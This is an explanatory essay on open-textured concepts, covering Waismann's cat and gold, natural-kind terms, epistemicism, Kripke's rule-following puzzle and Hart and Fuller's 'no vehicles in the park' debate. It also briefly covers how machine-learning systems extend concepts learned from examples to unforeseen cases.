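# Open-textured concepts and how trained AI systems extend them to new cases

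## What is an open-textured concept?

An open-textured concept is one that people apply easily to familiar cases, but in some unforeseen cases neither their habits of speech nor the facts settle whether it applies. Many everyday words, such as "cat", "house" and "mother", seem to work this way. Competent speakers can use them to sort the things they actually meet, but would have no answer for a strange enough thing. Philosophers of language have discussed open texture since 1945 and legal theorists since the 1960s. It also matters in machine learning, where engineers teach a system a concept by giving it examples, and the system must then apply the concept to cases unlike any of them.

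The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in his 1945 paper *Verifiability*. His German phrase was *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* (Ogleznev, 2022), the philosopher William Kneale suggested the English version.

### Waismann's cat and Waismann's gold

In Waismann's first example, someone says that there is a cat next door and goes to check. He sees the animal, and could stroke it and make it purr. But it might later grow to a gigantic size, or revive after death in conditions where ordinary cats stay dead. Nobody who taught him the word "cat" had such an animal in mind, and he may learn everything about it without finding a reason to call it a cat with extraordinary properties rather than a new species, or the reverse.

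Gold looks like a harder case for Waismann, because chemists had a precise criterion for it in the characteristic lines of its spectrum. He imagined a substance that looks like gold and passes every chemical test for gold, but emits a new sort of radiation. He answered the objection that such things do not happen by saying that they might, and that the possibility is enough. Chemists define gold to distinguish it from other metals and from alloys. This definition serves their present needs, but they overlook other directions in which they have set no limit.

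Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, turn these examples into a definition. A predicate P is an expression, such as "is a cat", that is true of some things and false of others. P is open-textured if there could be an object *a* such that nothing in the established use of P or in the non-linguistic facts determines whether P holds of *a*. Established use includes both ordinary talk and any attempt to lay down a meaning, so defining a word does not by itself stop it from being open-textured. The non-linguistic facts include everything a laboratory could find out about *a*. The object only has to be possible, so "cat" is open-textured now even though no cat has ever come back from the dead.

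In logic, a concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. Here, extending a concept means applying it to a new kind of case. An open-textured concept has possible cases where extending it and refusing to extend it would both be compatible with everything people have said and done so far.

Shapiro and Roberts trace many of these gaps in everyday words to presuppositions. Speakers take it for granted that cats stay roughly cat-sized and die only once. As long as those properties accompany the whiskers and the purring, nobody needs to decide which of them an animal must have to count as a cat. If an animal has some of them but not others, past usage doesn't settle whether it is a cat. Shapiro and Roberts do not claim that all open texture arises this way, but the explanation fits the cat well.

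### Vagueness, ambiguity and ignorance

Waismann insisted that open texture is different from vagueness. His examples of vague words were "heap" and "pink", which people use in a fluctuating way along a familiar scale. "Tall" is also vague, since a man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. People who need a more precise word can agree on a cut-off. Shapiro and Roberts suggest calling a man "tall" if and only if his height is at least 1.835 metres. The cut-off is arbitrary, but it works because everyone could see in advance where the doubtful cases lay.

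*Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, by the philosopher Kit Fine (1975), draws a similar distinction more formally. Fine calls a predicate extensionally vague if it has borderline cases, and intensionally vague if it could have them. In a world where every man had either a full head of hair or none, "bald" would have no borderline cases but would still be intensionally vague. Fine called this "roughly" Waismann's distinction, without the concern for what people can know.

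The line between vagueness and open texture is less clear than Waismann made it sound. If neither usage nor the facts decide whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall, then "tall" also satisfies the definition of open texture. Shapiro and Roberts note this difficulty but don't decide whether open texture is a kind of vagueness or vagueness a kind of open texture. For practical purposes, the useful difference is that vagueness produces unclear cases along a known scale, such as height, while open texture produces them in situations nobody has considered.

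Ambiguity is different again, because an ambiguous word has more than one settled meaning. "Child" can mean someone's offspring of any age or a young person, and a speaker can remove the ambiguity by saying which she meant. She cannot settle a borderline case that way. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* points out, she cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it; other people would take her to be adapting the word to a special purpose. Fine made the same contrast with invented words for numbers. Suppose a rule counts every number above 15 as "nice" and every number below 13 as not nice, but does not cover 13, 14 and 15. The word then has too little meaning. If "nice" instead has two separate definitions, "above 15" and "above 14", it has too much meaning, and 15 is nice only under the second definition.

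In cases of plain ignorance, a question has an answer, but the people asking it lack the means to find it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these relative borderline cases because they are borderline only relative to some method of inquiry. A mother who cannot tell by looking whether her son is obese can calculate his body mass index. Learning that identical twins have different fingerprints sometimes let detectives determine which twin had committed a murder. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method of inquiry would settle.

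It is easy to mistake a case whose answer is unknown for an open case, which has no answer. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage to its end, even though the question may sound unanswerable. Anyone who declares a case open therefore risks giving up an inquiry too early. Many philosophers make a related point about gold. They hold that words for natural kinds, such as chemical elements, refer to whatever underlying nature science discovers, so a new case has an answer even if nobody knows it yet.

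### Why a sharper rule does not close the gap

Shapiro and Roberts quote Waismann on the practical difference: "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot." This is because a rule has to mention the property it regulates. We can make "tall" more precise because we already know that the doubtful cases differ in height. To settle every possible doubt about "gold", chemists would have to know in advance every way in which a future substance might be unusual.

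They can respond to oddities one at a time. If the radiating substance turned up, they could settle that question by amending the definition to include or exclude it. But another substance might pass the amended test and be strange in some other way. Even the rule for "tall" has this weakness, because the figure of 1.835 metres doesn't settle how to classify a man whose height changes by ten centimetres from hour to hour. Waismann concluded that definitions of open-textured terms always remain open to correction, and he described open texture as something like the possibility of vagueness. Ogleznev compares this to the possibility of error, which is not itself a type of error and remains after someone corrects a particular mistake.

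Waismann used open texture to argue against verificationism, the Vienna Circle's doctrine that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it. As Margalit (1979) summarises the argument in *Open Texture*, no set of rules can fix how an empirical term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can envisage all of them. Statements that contain such terms can therefore never be conclusively verified, yet they plainly mean something, so complete verifiability cannot be the test of whether a statement is meaningful. Ogleznev reconstructs a more detailed version, in which verification is incomplete because the definitions of the terms are incomplete, and the definitions are incomplete because one could always add another detail to the description of an empirical thing.

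Waismann held that mathematical concepts such as natural number have a closed texture, since a rule generates all the numbers and leaves no room for an unexpected kind. Statements about numbers can still be hard to verify. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody can check them all. The difficulty is that there are infinitely many even numbers, not that the concept is open-textured. Waismann claimed only that most empirical concepts are open-textured. Vecht (2020), in *Open texture clarified*, goes further and argues that every concept is, except mathematical ones with an algebraic definition.

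*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) traces the idea to Ludwig Wittgenstein, with whom Waismann had worked. It argues that Waismann failed to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge, and that he was wrong to treat open texture as the possibility of vagueness. The first objection has some force against the cat story, which begins with a man trying to make certain of something. It has much less force against Shapiro and Roberts's definition, which concerns what a word's use and the facts determine, not what anybody can find out. H. L. A. Hart applied the term to legal rules in 1961, but Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that Hart was describing a different phenomenon.

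Open texture does not make a word defective. *Vagueness and Family Resemblance* (Ben-Yami, 2015) sets out Wittgenstein's defence of vague concepts against the demand for sharp boundaries. He pointed out that "Stay roughly here", said with a gesture at the ground, may work perfectly well. The same defence applies to open texture. Shapiro and Roberts similarly separate clarity from precision. A term is precise if its extension is fixed in every conceivable situation, which is perhaps true only in rigorous mathematics, and clear if speakers can tell how it applies in the situations where they actually use it. For most purposes clarity is enough, as long as the situations stay within the normal range.

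### Concepts learned from examples

Machine learning makes the question of what happens outside that range unusually concrete. An engineer who wants a program to recognise cats collects many thousands of photographs and labels each with the correct answer, "cat" or "not a cat", without writing down a definition of a cat. The program contains many adjustable numerical settings, and at first its answers are little better than guesses. A training procedure compares each answer with the label and changes the settings slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the program gives the right answer for nearly all the photographs, and usually for new photographs of the same sort.

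A feature is a property of the input that the program's answer depends on. An engineer would hope for features like pointed ears and fur texture. A sofa in the background might also become a feature if most of the cats in the photographs were sitting on sofas.

The training distribution is the range of cases from which the examples come, together with how common each sort of case is. Cases that differ in kind from the training examples are off-distribution. For a program trained only on photographs, another photograph of a tabby in a kitchen is well within the distribution, but a charcoal drawing of a cat is off-distribution. Waismann's giant cat is off-distribution for people too, since they learned the word from ordinary cats.

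Some systems learn by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. For these, engineers write a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A cleaning robot might earn a point for each piece of litter it puts in a bin. "Litter" is an ordinary open-textured word, and the engineers have to turn it into something a machine can score.

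Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Developers then usually fine-tune them, which means training them further on a smaller, targeted set of examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Several developers also write a model spec, a plain-language statement of how the model should behave, which some of them call a constitution. Words such as "harm" and "honest" are still open-textured in these documents. A feature or goal that worked well in training may also break down when the system moves to a wider environment or a richer model of the world, which some researchers call model splintering.

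### Unstated intentions and undetermined cases

When a system's training data do not supply the answer to an off-distribution case, people may have an answer that the data do not show, or they may not have one yet.

Suppose someone going on holiday asks a neighbour to water all the plants in the flat, and one of them is plastic. The request did not mention plastic plants, and the owner may never have thought about them, but nearly everyone would agree that the neighbour should not water that one. This is an unstated intention, meaning a new case on which people would agree about the answer even though the instructions or the training data do not contain it. A hairless cat is a similar case for a program whose training photographs show only furry ones.

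The word "mother" is an example of the other kind, which Shapiro and Roberts take from the philosopher Simon Blackburn. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually brought it up. Once medicine allows one woman to supply the egg, another to carry the foetus and a third to rear the baby, Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which of them is the "real" mother. The case is undetermined because people's use of the word and their intentions do not yet fix an answer. A community can respond by deciding on an answer, letting the word take on several senses, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother", all of which add something that was not there before.

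A test for telling the two apart is older than the term "open texture". In a 1902 dictionary entry, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce asked whether the speaker, if he had considered the case, would have taken his words to exclude it or allow it. If there is a definite answer, an interpreter who is uncertain can find it by learning more about the speaker. There is no definite answer if the speaker's own habits of language were indeterminate.

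The owner of the plastic plant passes this test at once. Someone who had used the word "mother" all her life might not, however carefully an interpreter questioned her, and any answer she gave might be one she decided on the spot. A set of training examples with no plastic plants or egg donors seems to provide no information about either case.

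## Does a new case have a right answer before anyone decides it?

Under Peirce's test, some questions about a word may have no answer yet. Some philosophers disagree and think a new case already has a right answer, even if scientists haven't discovered it yet or nobody ever will. The dispute matters when we judge how a person or a machine has extended a concept, because the extension can be mistaken only if the case already had a right answer.

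### Three women and one word

Blackburn's example of "mother" is a good everyday case for Waismann's side. Suppose Anna supplies an ovum, Beth carries the foetus and Carla rears the child. Earlier speakers knew about adoptive mothers and stepmothers, so they had some practice in separating rearing a child from the other two roles, but none in separating supplying the ovum from carrying the foetus. A speaker could now call all, some or none of the three women mothers, which gives eight possible answers.

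The argument for calling the question open is that nothing seems to make any one of the eight answers right. Earlier speakers mostly applied "mother" to women who played every role, so their examples fit Anna, Beth and Carla equally well. Schloeder, in *Do Kind Terms Denote Kinds?*, considers the reply that the word always stood for a combination of the two biological roles. If a mother had to play both, neither Anna nor Beth is the mother, and if one role was enough, both are. Both answers are definite, but earlier usage gives no reason to choose "both roles" over "at least one".

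Schloeder adds that "right" and "wrong" here mean right and wrong according to the word's prior meaning. People may have other reasons for preferring an answer. A judge in a custody dispute, for example, would consider the child's welfare, but she could not settle the dispute by pointing out how people had always used the word "mother".

The three remedies that Shapiro and Roberts list have different effects. If a legislature decides that the woman who gives birth is the mother for all legal purposes, Anna and Carla lose any claim that depends on the word. If the word takes on several senses, a doctor asking about hereditary disease will mean Anna by "the mother", a midwife will mean Beth, and a teacher will mean Carla. New terms such as "biological mother" and "gestational mother" make it easy to describe the situation without arguing about it, but they don't determine who inherits under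 an old will that leaves money to "the child's mother".

Any of these remedies can leave some open texture. Fertility clinics can now combine the nucleus of one woman's egg with the rest of another's, and it is unclear whether "biological mother" applies to only one of the women.

Communities make such decisions even in mathematics, where Waismann thought concepts were closed. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, retells a history that the philosopher Imre Lakatos presented as a classroom dialogue. Leonhard Euler noticed that for familiar polyhedra (solids with flat faces), the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is always 2. A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a picture frame made of four mitred bars has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0.

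Mathematicians had proved theorems about polyhedra since antiquity without a definition that settled whether the frame was one. Some of Lakatos's characters dismiss the frame as a "monster" and not a polyhedron. Others restrict Euler's formula to simple convex solids, or accept the counterexample and look for a more general theorem that covers both sorts of solid. Shapiro concludes that it was not determinate whether the frame counted as a polyhedron. He also says that restricting the formula and generalising it both proved fruitful, so there can be good mathematical reasons for a decision even if the old concept did not require it.

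### Answers that science discovers

Gold seems to differ from motherhood more than Waismann thought. In the 1970s the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that words such as "gold" and "water" refer to kinds of stuff whose nature speakers may know nothing about. On Kripke's account, someone picks out a sample and in effect names "that kind of thing". *Putnam on Natural-Kind Terms* cites Putnam's similar account of "water", on which the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the sample. Chemists then find out what makes something the same liquid.

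Putnam's best-known illustration was Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before modern chemistry, nobody could have told the two liquids apart. Putnam held that even then the liquid on Twin Earth was not water, and that an early visitor who called it water would have been wrong. If he was right, the question of whether it was water had a right answer before anyone could find it out.

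The strongest argument for this view is that people can be mistaken about gold. A prospector who took pyrite for gold made an error, and we don't say he was using the word correctly in a looser sense. The view also explains how chemists from different centuries can disagree about the same substance. If the meaning of "gold" changed with each new test, they would only be talking about different things. Kripke would therefore say that Waismann's radiating substance is gold if its atoms have 79 protons, whatever else it does.

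One difficulty is that every sample belongs to many kinds at once. A cat is also a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal, so pointing at one and naming "that kind of thing" does not obviously name cats. Philosophers call this the qua-problem. Schloeder describes two responses. P. Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher add to the act of naming some description and a set of foils, which are things the word is not meant to apply to. J. T. Reinikainen holds that the word picks out whatever property explains most of the sample's other properties and why they occur together. For water, this is its molecular structure.

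Shapiro and Roberts neither accept nor reject the metaphysics behind the view, but they have two reservations about how widely it applies. The first is that classification depends on purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, a botanist groups them with oranges, and neither is mistaken. Putnam agreed that the importance of a property depends on people's interests, but he gave priority to the interests of science. Shapiro and Roberts see no reason why scientific purposes should always determine what a word applies to.

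Their second reservation is that the view covers only worlds sufficiently like ours. Physicists and chemists study possibilities in which the fundamental principles of the actual universe hold, and biologists study creatures with evolutionary histories like those on Earth, so none of them is trying to classify every conceivable object. Shapiro and Roberts also ask what makes a word a natural-kind term. Speakers presumably have to intend it as one, but it is unclear whose intentions count. Words like "chair" and "house" look like poor candidates, and so does "harm", since it is hard to imagine scientists discovering its hidden nature in a laboratory.

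According to *Externalism without Essentialism*, Putnam later moved away from Kripke's claim that kinds have essences. The paper calls that claim untenable given how scientists classify things.

### Was Radium G lead?

Schloeder tests the natural-kind view on an element, where it should work best. In 1913 the chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table contained over forty substances. Those sharing a place had different weights, but no chemical method could separate them. One of the substances was Radium G, the end-product of radium's decay. Soddy expected it to behave chemically like lead, but its calculated weight was 206.0, compared with the accepted 207.1 for lead.

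Chemists had never needed to ask whether "lead" meant everything with a certain chemical behaviour or only what also had a certain weight. In the same year, Soddy called the inseparable substances distinct elements in one paper and predicted in another that end-products such as Radium G would be lead. His colleague Alexander Russell had suggested that Radium G was a different element inseparable from lead. For about a decade, chemists described such substances both as distinct elements and as forms of the same element, until "isotopes of one element" became standard. Schloeder finds no debate in the publications about which substances were "really" lead.

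Schloeder argues that this history would be puzzling if Kripke were right. If the original naming of lead had fixed what the word referred to, there was already a fact about whether Radium G was lead, and scientists should have discovered it instead of choosing an answer for convenience. But it is hard to say what measurement could have settled the question, since people could agree that Radium G and ordinary lead differed in weight but not chemically, whether or not they called Radium G lead. Schloeder concludes that the old meaning left the choice open.

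A defender of Kripke could reply that nobody discussed the prior meaning of "lead" because other considerations mattered more, such as keeping the periodic table tidy. Schloeder answers that the chemists would then have overridden a fact for the sake of elegance, which would be bad science. A referee for the paper suggested instead that the chemists' decision concerned only the technical term "element" and left the everyday word "lead" alone. Schloeder objects that Kripke's view would then lose much of its appeal, which lay in the idea that science tells us about the things our ordinary words refer to.

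The lack of a debate is only indirect evidence about what a word meant. Still, the case seems to show that knowing a substance's chemistry and weight can leave open how to classify it. It gives the prospector no grounds for counting his pyrite as gold, because pyrite differs from gold in both chemistry and weight.

Schloeder also discusses an example from the philosopher Joseph LaPorte. In 1996 a group of biologists announced in *Nature* that the guinea pig is not a rodent, because guinea pigs appeared to be more distantly related to rats and mice than primates are. LaPorte pointed out that biologists could instead have counted primates as rodents, or kept the traditional list of rodents and stopped treating it as a group defined by descent. Biologists can discover which animals descend from which, but LaPorte argues that the earlier use of "rodent" did not determine which response they should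 choose.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists believe that new cases have right answers, and their view doesn't depend on hidden natures. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, who defended this position in *Vagueness* (1994), holds that a man becomes tall at an exact height, but that we cannot know what it is. An epistemicist about "mother" would say that one of the eight answers is true.

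Part of the argument comes from logic. It seems undeniable that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it describes them. Suppose that "Beth is the mother" is neither true nor false. Then Beth is not the mother, because if she were, the sentence would be true. But if Beth is not the mother, the sentence is false, which contradicts the supposition, so the sentence must be either true or false.

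Williamson also explains why nobody could know where the boundary lies. Its position depends on how a whole community uses the word, and a slight difference in that use would have moved it by a millimetre or so. Someone who guessed 1.812 metres would have made the same guess if the boundary had been at 1.813, so even a correct guess would be too lucky to count as knowledge.

Waismann's defenders can resist the logical argument in at least two ways. The principles about truth already cause trouble with the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", so perhaps they need restricting elsewhere too. Defenders can also avoid claiming that a sentence applying the word to a new case is neither true nor false, because Shapiro and Roberts's definition of open texture only requires that nothing in the word's use or in the facts determines an answer.

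The main objection to epistemicism is that it is hard to see what could put a word's boundary in one exact place. Williamson answers that people's use of the word fixes the boundary, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. This is easier to believe for "tall" than for "mother", because people have made millions of judgements about men's heights, whereas nobody had made any about women who shared the biological roles of a mother. Epistemicism therefore looks weaker as an account of open texture than of vagueness. In law, Ronald Dworkin also held that hard cases have right answers, but he thought judges could find them by argument.

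### Plus and quus

If past use cannot settle who the mother is, it may not settle anything. Kripke raised this doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), using an argument he found in Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. She is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that she should have said 5, given what she meant by "plus" in the past. Perhaps she meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Every sum she did before this one fits quus as well as it fits plus.

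She might reply that she was following a method, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together. But her past use of "count" was also limited to smaller heaps, and the sceptic can reinterpret that word in the same way. She might also say that she was always disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that a disposition shows only what she would say, not what she should say, because people are disposed to make mistakes. He concluded that no fact about her alone makes 125 the correct continuation. We treat her as meaning plus because her answers agree with those of the people around her, who would correct her if she said 5. Nelson Goodman had earlier invented the colour word "grue" to raise a similar puzzle about prediction.

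Kripke's doubt is much wider than Waismann's. It applies to every word and to ordinary cases, including arithmetic, where Waismann thought there was no open texture. Waismann took it for granted that "cat" applies to the tabby next door and doubted only whether it applied to certain strange animals. Everyone agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, and Kripke's puzzle is what makes that answer correct. But competent speakers presented with Anna, Beth and Carla may not agree on any answer.

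Shapiro and Roberts say that open texture should not lead to Kripke's general scepticism unless one insists that a word's meaning, together with the facts, must determine what it applies to in all circumstances. Without that demand, one can accept that a word has a meaning and still leaves some cases open.

### Islanders and an aeroplane

The order in which people meet new things can also affect how they extend a word. The philosopher Mark Wilson illustrated this in 1982 with a story about Druids on an isolated island. In Henry Jackman's later adaptation, all the birds on the island fly and nothing else there does. The islanders call each of these birds an "ave". They believe that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things, and they have never had to choose between the two beliefs.

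One day they see an aeroplane overhead for the first time. They call it an ave, and later conclude that some aves are not alive. If they had instead first found a crashed aeroplane in the jungle, they would have seen a large metal object with people sheltering in it and would not have called it an ave. After learning that such things fly, they would have concluded that aves are not the only things that can. The word, its past use and the kind of aeroplane are the same in both cases, but the word ends up with different extensions. In either case, they could feel that they were only applying the word as they always had.

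For Waismann, the story shows a community settling an open question without noticing. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, Jackman draws the more surprising conclusion that later use helps determine what a word meant earlier. We ordinarily take past speakers to have meant something more definite than their use up to that time could have settled, and he argues that we should count later use so that we can keep doing this and still base meaning on use. What an islander meant by saying "Only aves can fly" the day before the aeroplane came would then depend partly on how the islanders went on to use "aves".

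This gives the new case a right answer, but the answer depends on chance. If the islanders had walked into the jungle a day earlier, the same sentence, spoken in the same circumstances, would have had a different meaning.

### When "mass" had two successors

In other cases, a new theory shows that two properties people had assumed always go together can belong to different things. Hartry Field discussed the most famous example in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). In Newton's physics, a body's mass is the same for every observer, and its momentum equals its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's theory of relativity, no single quantity has both properties.

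A body's momentum is its relativistic mass, not its proper mass, multiplied by its velocity. Proper mass is the same for every observer, but relativistic mass increases with the body's speed relative to the observer. Relativistic mass is m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is the proper mass, v is the speed and c is the speed of light. At 300 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner, the two masses differ by about one part in two trillion. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, the relativistic mass is 25 per cent larger than the proper mass.

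Field held that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both proper mass and relativistic mass, rather than to just one of them or to nothing at all. As Schloeder explains, a simple sentence containing the old word is true on this account if it is true on both readings. A sentence that is true on only one reading is neither true nor false. Field could therefore credit Newton with many true statements about mass without deciding which quantity he meant.

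Schloeder doubts that partial reference can explain open texture. If "lead" had partially referred to each isotope, "Radium G is lead" would have been neither true nor false. Schloeder regards that as one more definite fact for scientists to respect, and thinks it would have favoured giving up the word "lead" over either of the other choices. This objection seems too strong, because anyone who calls a question open also makes a claim about the word, and that claim need not favour any particular way of settling the question.

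Sometimes a word's users are committed to two principles that conflict in new cases. Shapiro gives the example of two collections being "the same size". People had long held that a whole is larger than any of its parts, and also that two collections are the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. These principles agree for finite collections but conflict for infinite ones. The even numbers are only part of the whole numbers, yet they can be paired with them, 2 with 1, 4 with 2 and so on. Georg Cantor kept the pairing principle and gave up the other, and mathematicians followed him. Paolo Mancosu has since shown that a consistent theory can also be built on the whole-part principle, although Shapiro finds it much less elegant.

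### Correct, permissible or merely chosen

Each of these views implies a different way to judge someone who extends a concept to a new case. If Putnam and Kripke are right about a word, the extension is correct or incorrect, and investigation can show which. A program that classified pyrite as gold would be wrong even if everyone who labelled its training examples had made the same mistake. For an epistemicist, the extension is also correct or incorrect, but in a borderline case nobody can know which. On Jackman's view, a verdict may have to wait for later usage. Someone who accepts Kripke's conclusion about rules would compare the extension with what the community agrees on, which is not much help when the community has not yet formed a view.

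If Waismann is right about a case, more than one extension is permissible, meaning compatible with everything people had said and done before. The settled cases still limit what is permissible. Someone may decide that Beth is the mother, but calling the midwife the mother would be a misuse of the word.

An extension that is merely chosen in this sense can still be good or bad. Mathematicians preferred some definitions of "polyhedron" because they led to better theorems, and chemists apparently found it convenient to keep one element in each place in the periodic table. Other people can dispute these reasons, but presenting the choice as a discovery makes that harder.

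No single view seems right for every word. Putnam's view fits pyrite well, and Waismann's fits "mother" and probably Radium G. It helps to ask what observation would settle the question. An assay would settle whether a nugget is gold, but Soddy could not have settled whether to call Radium G lead by weighing it.

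## How do courts apply a general word to cases its authors did not foresee?

Chemists could describe Radium G both as lead and as a separate element for about a decade without much harm, but a judge cannot leave a case undecided that long. If a park keeper fines a man for riding an electric scooter and the man replies that a scooter is not a "vehicle", the court has to decide for one of them, even if the word's past use doesn't settle the matter. Courts therefore have long experience of extending general words to new cases, and legal philosophers disagree about what judges are doing when they do this.

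### Core and penumbra

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a legal rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart called the settled cases the core of the rule and the disputed cases its penumbra. A case in the penumbra shares some features with the standard case but lacks others or has extra ones.

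Hart thought that a general rule needs a core of clear cases, because otherwise lawmakers could not tell anyone what to do. He also thought that it will always have a penumbra of unclear cases, because nature and human inventors keep producing variants of familiar things. Deduction cannot settle these cases, because a judge applying a ban on vehicles must decide whether an object is a vehicle before she can deduce that it is forbidden.

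A judge may hide from himself that he is choosing whether a general word covers a new case. In Hart's example, the judge thinks of an ordinary car and notes that it is normally used on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. He then treats these three features as the definition of "vehicle" in every law. Under a rule banning vehicles from a park, he would have to exclude an electric toy car but admit bicycles and aeroplanes, whatever the consequences. Hart thought that a sensible judge would instead consider the aims of the rule and choose between the possible interpretations. Lawyers call this choice judicial discretion. The judge can give good or bad reasons for it, but either way he is adding to the law rather than reporting what it already was.

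Hart was criticizing the American legal realists of the 1930s, some of whom doubted that rules control judges' decisions at all. He thought they had spent too long on difficult appeals. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, adds that the realist Karl Llewellyn knew how unusual such cases were. Llewellyn compared litigated cases among ordinary disputes to sleeping sickness in normal life. Most drivers who see a "no vehicles" sign turn round, so their cases never reach court.

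Some rules have almost no core of clear cases. Montana once required only that drivers go at a "reasonable and prudent" speed, and many American states tell judges to decide custody disputes in the "best interests" of the child. Schauer thinks Hart would have said that judges use discretion every time they apply such a rule, except where earlier decisions guide them.

### Why the rules run out

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot settle every case in advance. The first is ignorance of fact, since they do not know what combinations of circumstances will arise. The second is indeterminacy of aim. A council that bans vehicles from a park has cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and has decided that peace there is worth the inconvenience of keeping them out. If it has never thought about children's electric cars, it has not decided whether peace matters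 more than the children's enjoyment.

Ignorance of fact alone would cause much less trouble. A judge could ask Peirce's question about the council, which is what it would have said if it had considered the new case. Where the answer is obvious, the council had an unstated intention, and the judge can follow it. But the councillors might have split evenly over the electric cars. In that case they had no common intention for her to find, and she has to make part of the decision herself.

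### A truck on a pedestal

In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller (1958) accepted that some cases are harder than others but objected to Hart's explanation of the easy ones. As Fuller understood him, Hart believed that a word like "vehicle" has standard instances that remain the same in every context, so a judge can apply a rule to them without asking what the rule is for. Fuller asked what Hart would say if local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, and other residents who thought it an eyesore appealed to the "no vehicles" rule.

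If the truck is a standard vehicle, the rule seems to ban a harmless monument. Fuller concluded that people consult a rule's purpose even in easy cases, but so quickly that they do not notice. A noisy car has to stay out whether the council wanted to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there, so nobody needs to choose between these purposes or worry about the difference between a Ford and a Cadillac.

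Fuller's other example was a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning is asleep, sitting upright and snoring gently. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but a policeman arrests him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge would be disloyal to the law if she fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger, and he plainly thought she would not.

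Schauer prefers the example of the sleeping passenger to that of the truck, because someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle. The passenger was certainly asleep, so a judge who lets him go cannot say that the word "sleep" was unclear and has to admit that she is departing from it.

### What Hart conceded and what Schauer defends

According to Schauer, Hart conceded in 1983 that the line between a rule's core and its penumbra need not depend on the rule's wording. A legal system could instead draw the line by the rule's purpose or the lawmakers' intention, and its judges might then allow the truck. Fuller thought that reading rules by their purpose was part of what makes something law, but Hart still saw it as only one way to run a legal system.

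Schauer defends Hart's view of language more firmly than Hart did. He points out that Fuller's example of a truck used as a memorial is striking only because "vehicle" has a meaning before anyone asks about this park or this rule, which is what Fuller wanted to deny. If the patriots had proposed a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought of the "no vehicles" rule. Schauer also notes that people understand new sentences, which would be impossible if words got all their meaning from the occasion on which they were used. For example, an American lawyer who knows nothing about corporate insolvency can still follow much of a New Zealand statute on the subject.

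Even when a rule's words are clear, a judge has to decide whether to follow them if the result is bad. Schauer thinks judges sometimes should, a practice called formalism. A legal system may accept some foolish results because it does not want every judge, official and police officer to rewrite rules whenever they think they can do better. They may also be wrong about which result is best.

American courts have sometimes followed a law's purpose and sometimes its words. In 1868 the Supreme Court decided that a law against obstructing the mail did not apply to an officer who had arrested a mail carrier. But in 1978 it protected the habitat of the snail darter, a three-inch fish, at a cost of millions of dollars, because the Endangered Species Act plainly required it. In 1985 it enforced a requirement to file papers "prior to December 31", despite the argument that Congress had obviously meant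 to include the 31st.

### Dworkin's right answers

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected the idea that judges make new law when existing rules don't settle a case. One of his main examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case. Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, and the majority admitted that, read literally, it gave Palmer the property. The court still refused to let him inherit, on the principle that nobody should profit from his own wrong.

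Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, even though no legislature had enacted it. In his view, a rule either applies to a case or does not, but a judge has to weigh a principle against other principles. To decide a hard case, she looks for the principles that best fit and justify the statutes and earlier decisions as a whole. Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules who had enough time and ability to do this perfectly. He believed that one side normally has a right to win, even when competent lawyers disagree, and that the judge's job is to find out which.

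If Dworkin is right, the scooter rider's case may have an answer even though the word "vehicle" does not supply one, and the judge would find it by moral and legal argument. Dworkin can also explain why lawyers argue as if such cases had right answers, and why a losing party would feel cheated if the judge announced that she had made up a new rule and applied it to his past conduct.

Hart had considered and rejected a similar view in 1958, on which the aims that guide judges are already "latent" in the rule. He argued that we can describe the same decisions less mysteriously by saying that laws are incomplete and that judges complete them in light of social aims. He also objected that the view makes every legal question look like a question in the penumbra, so that even the ban on cars seems open to reconsideration.

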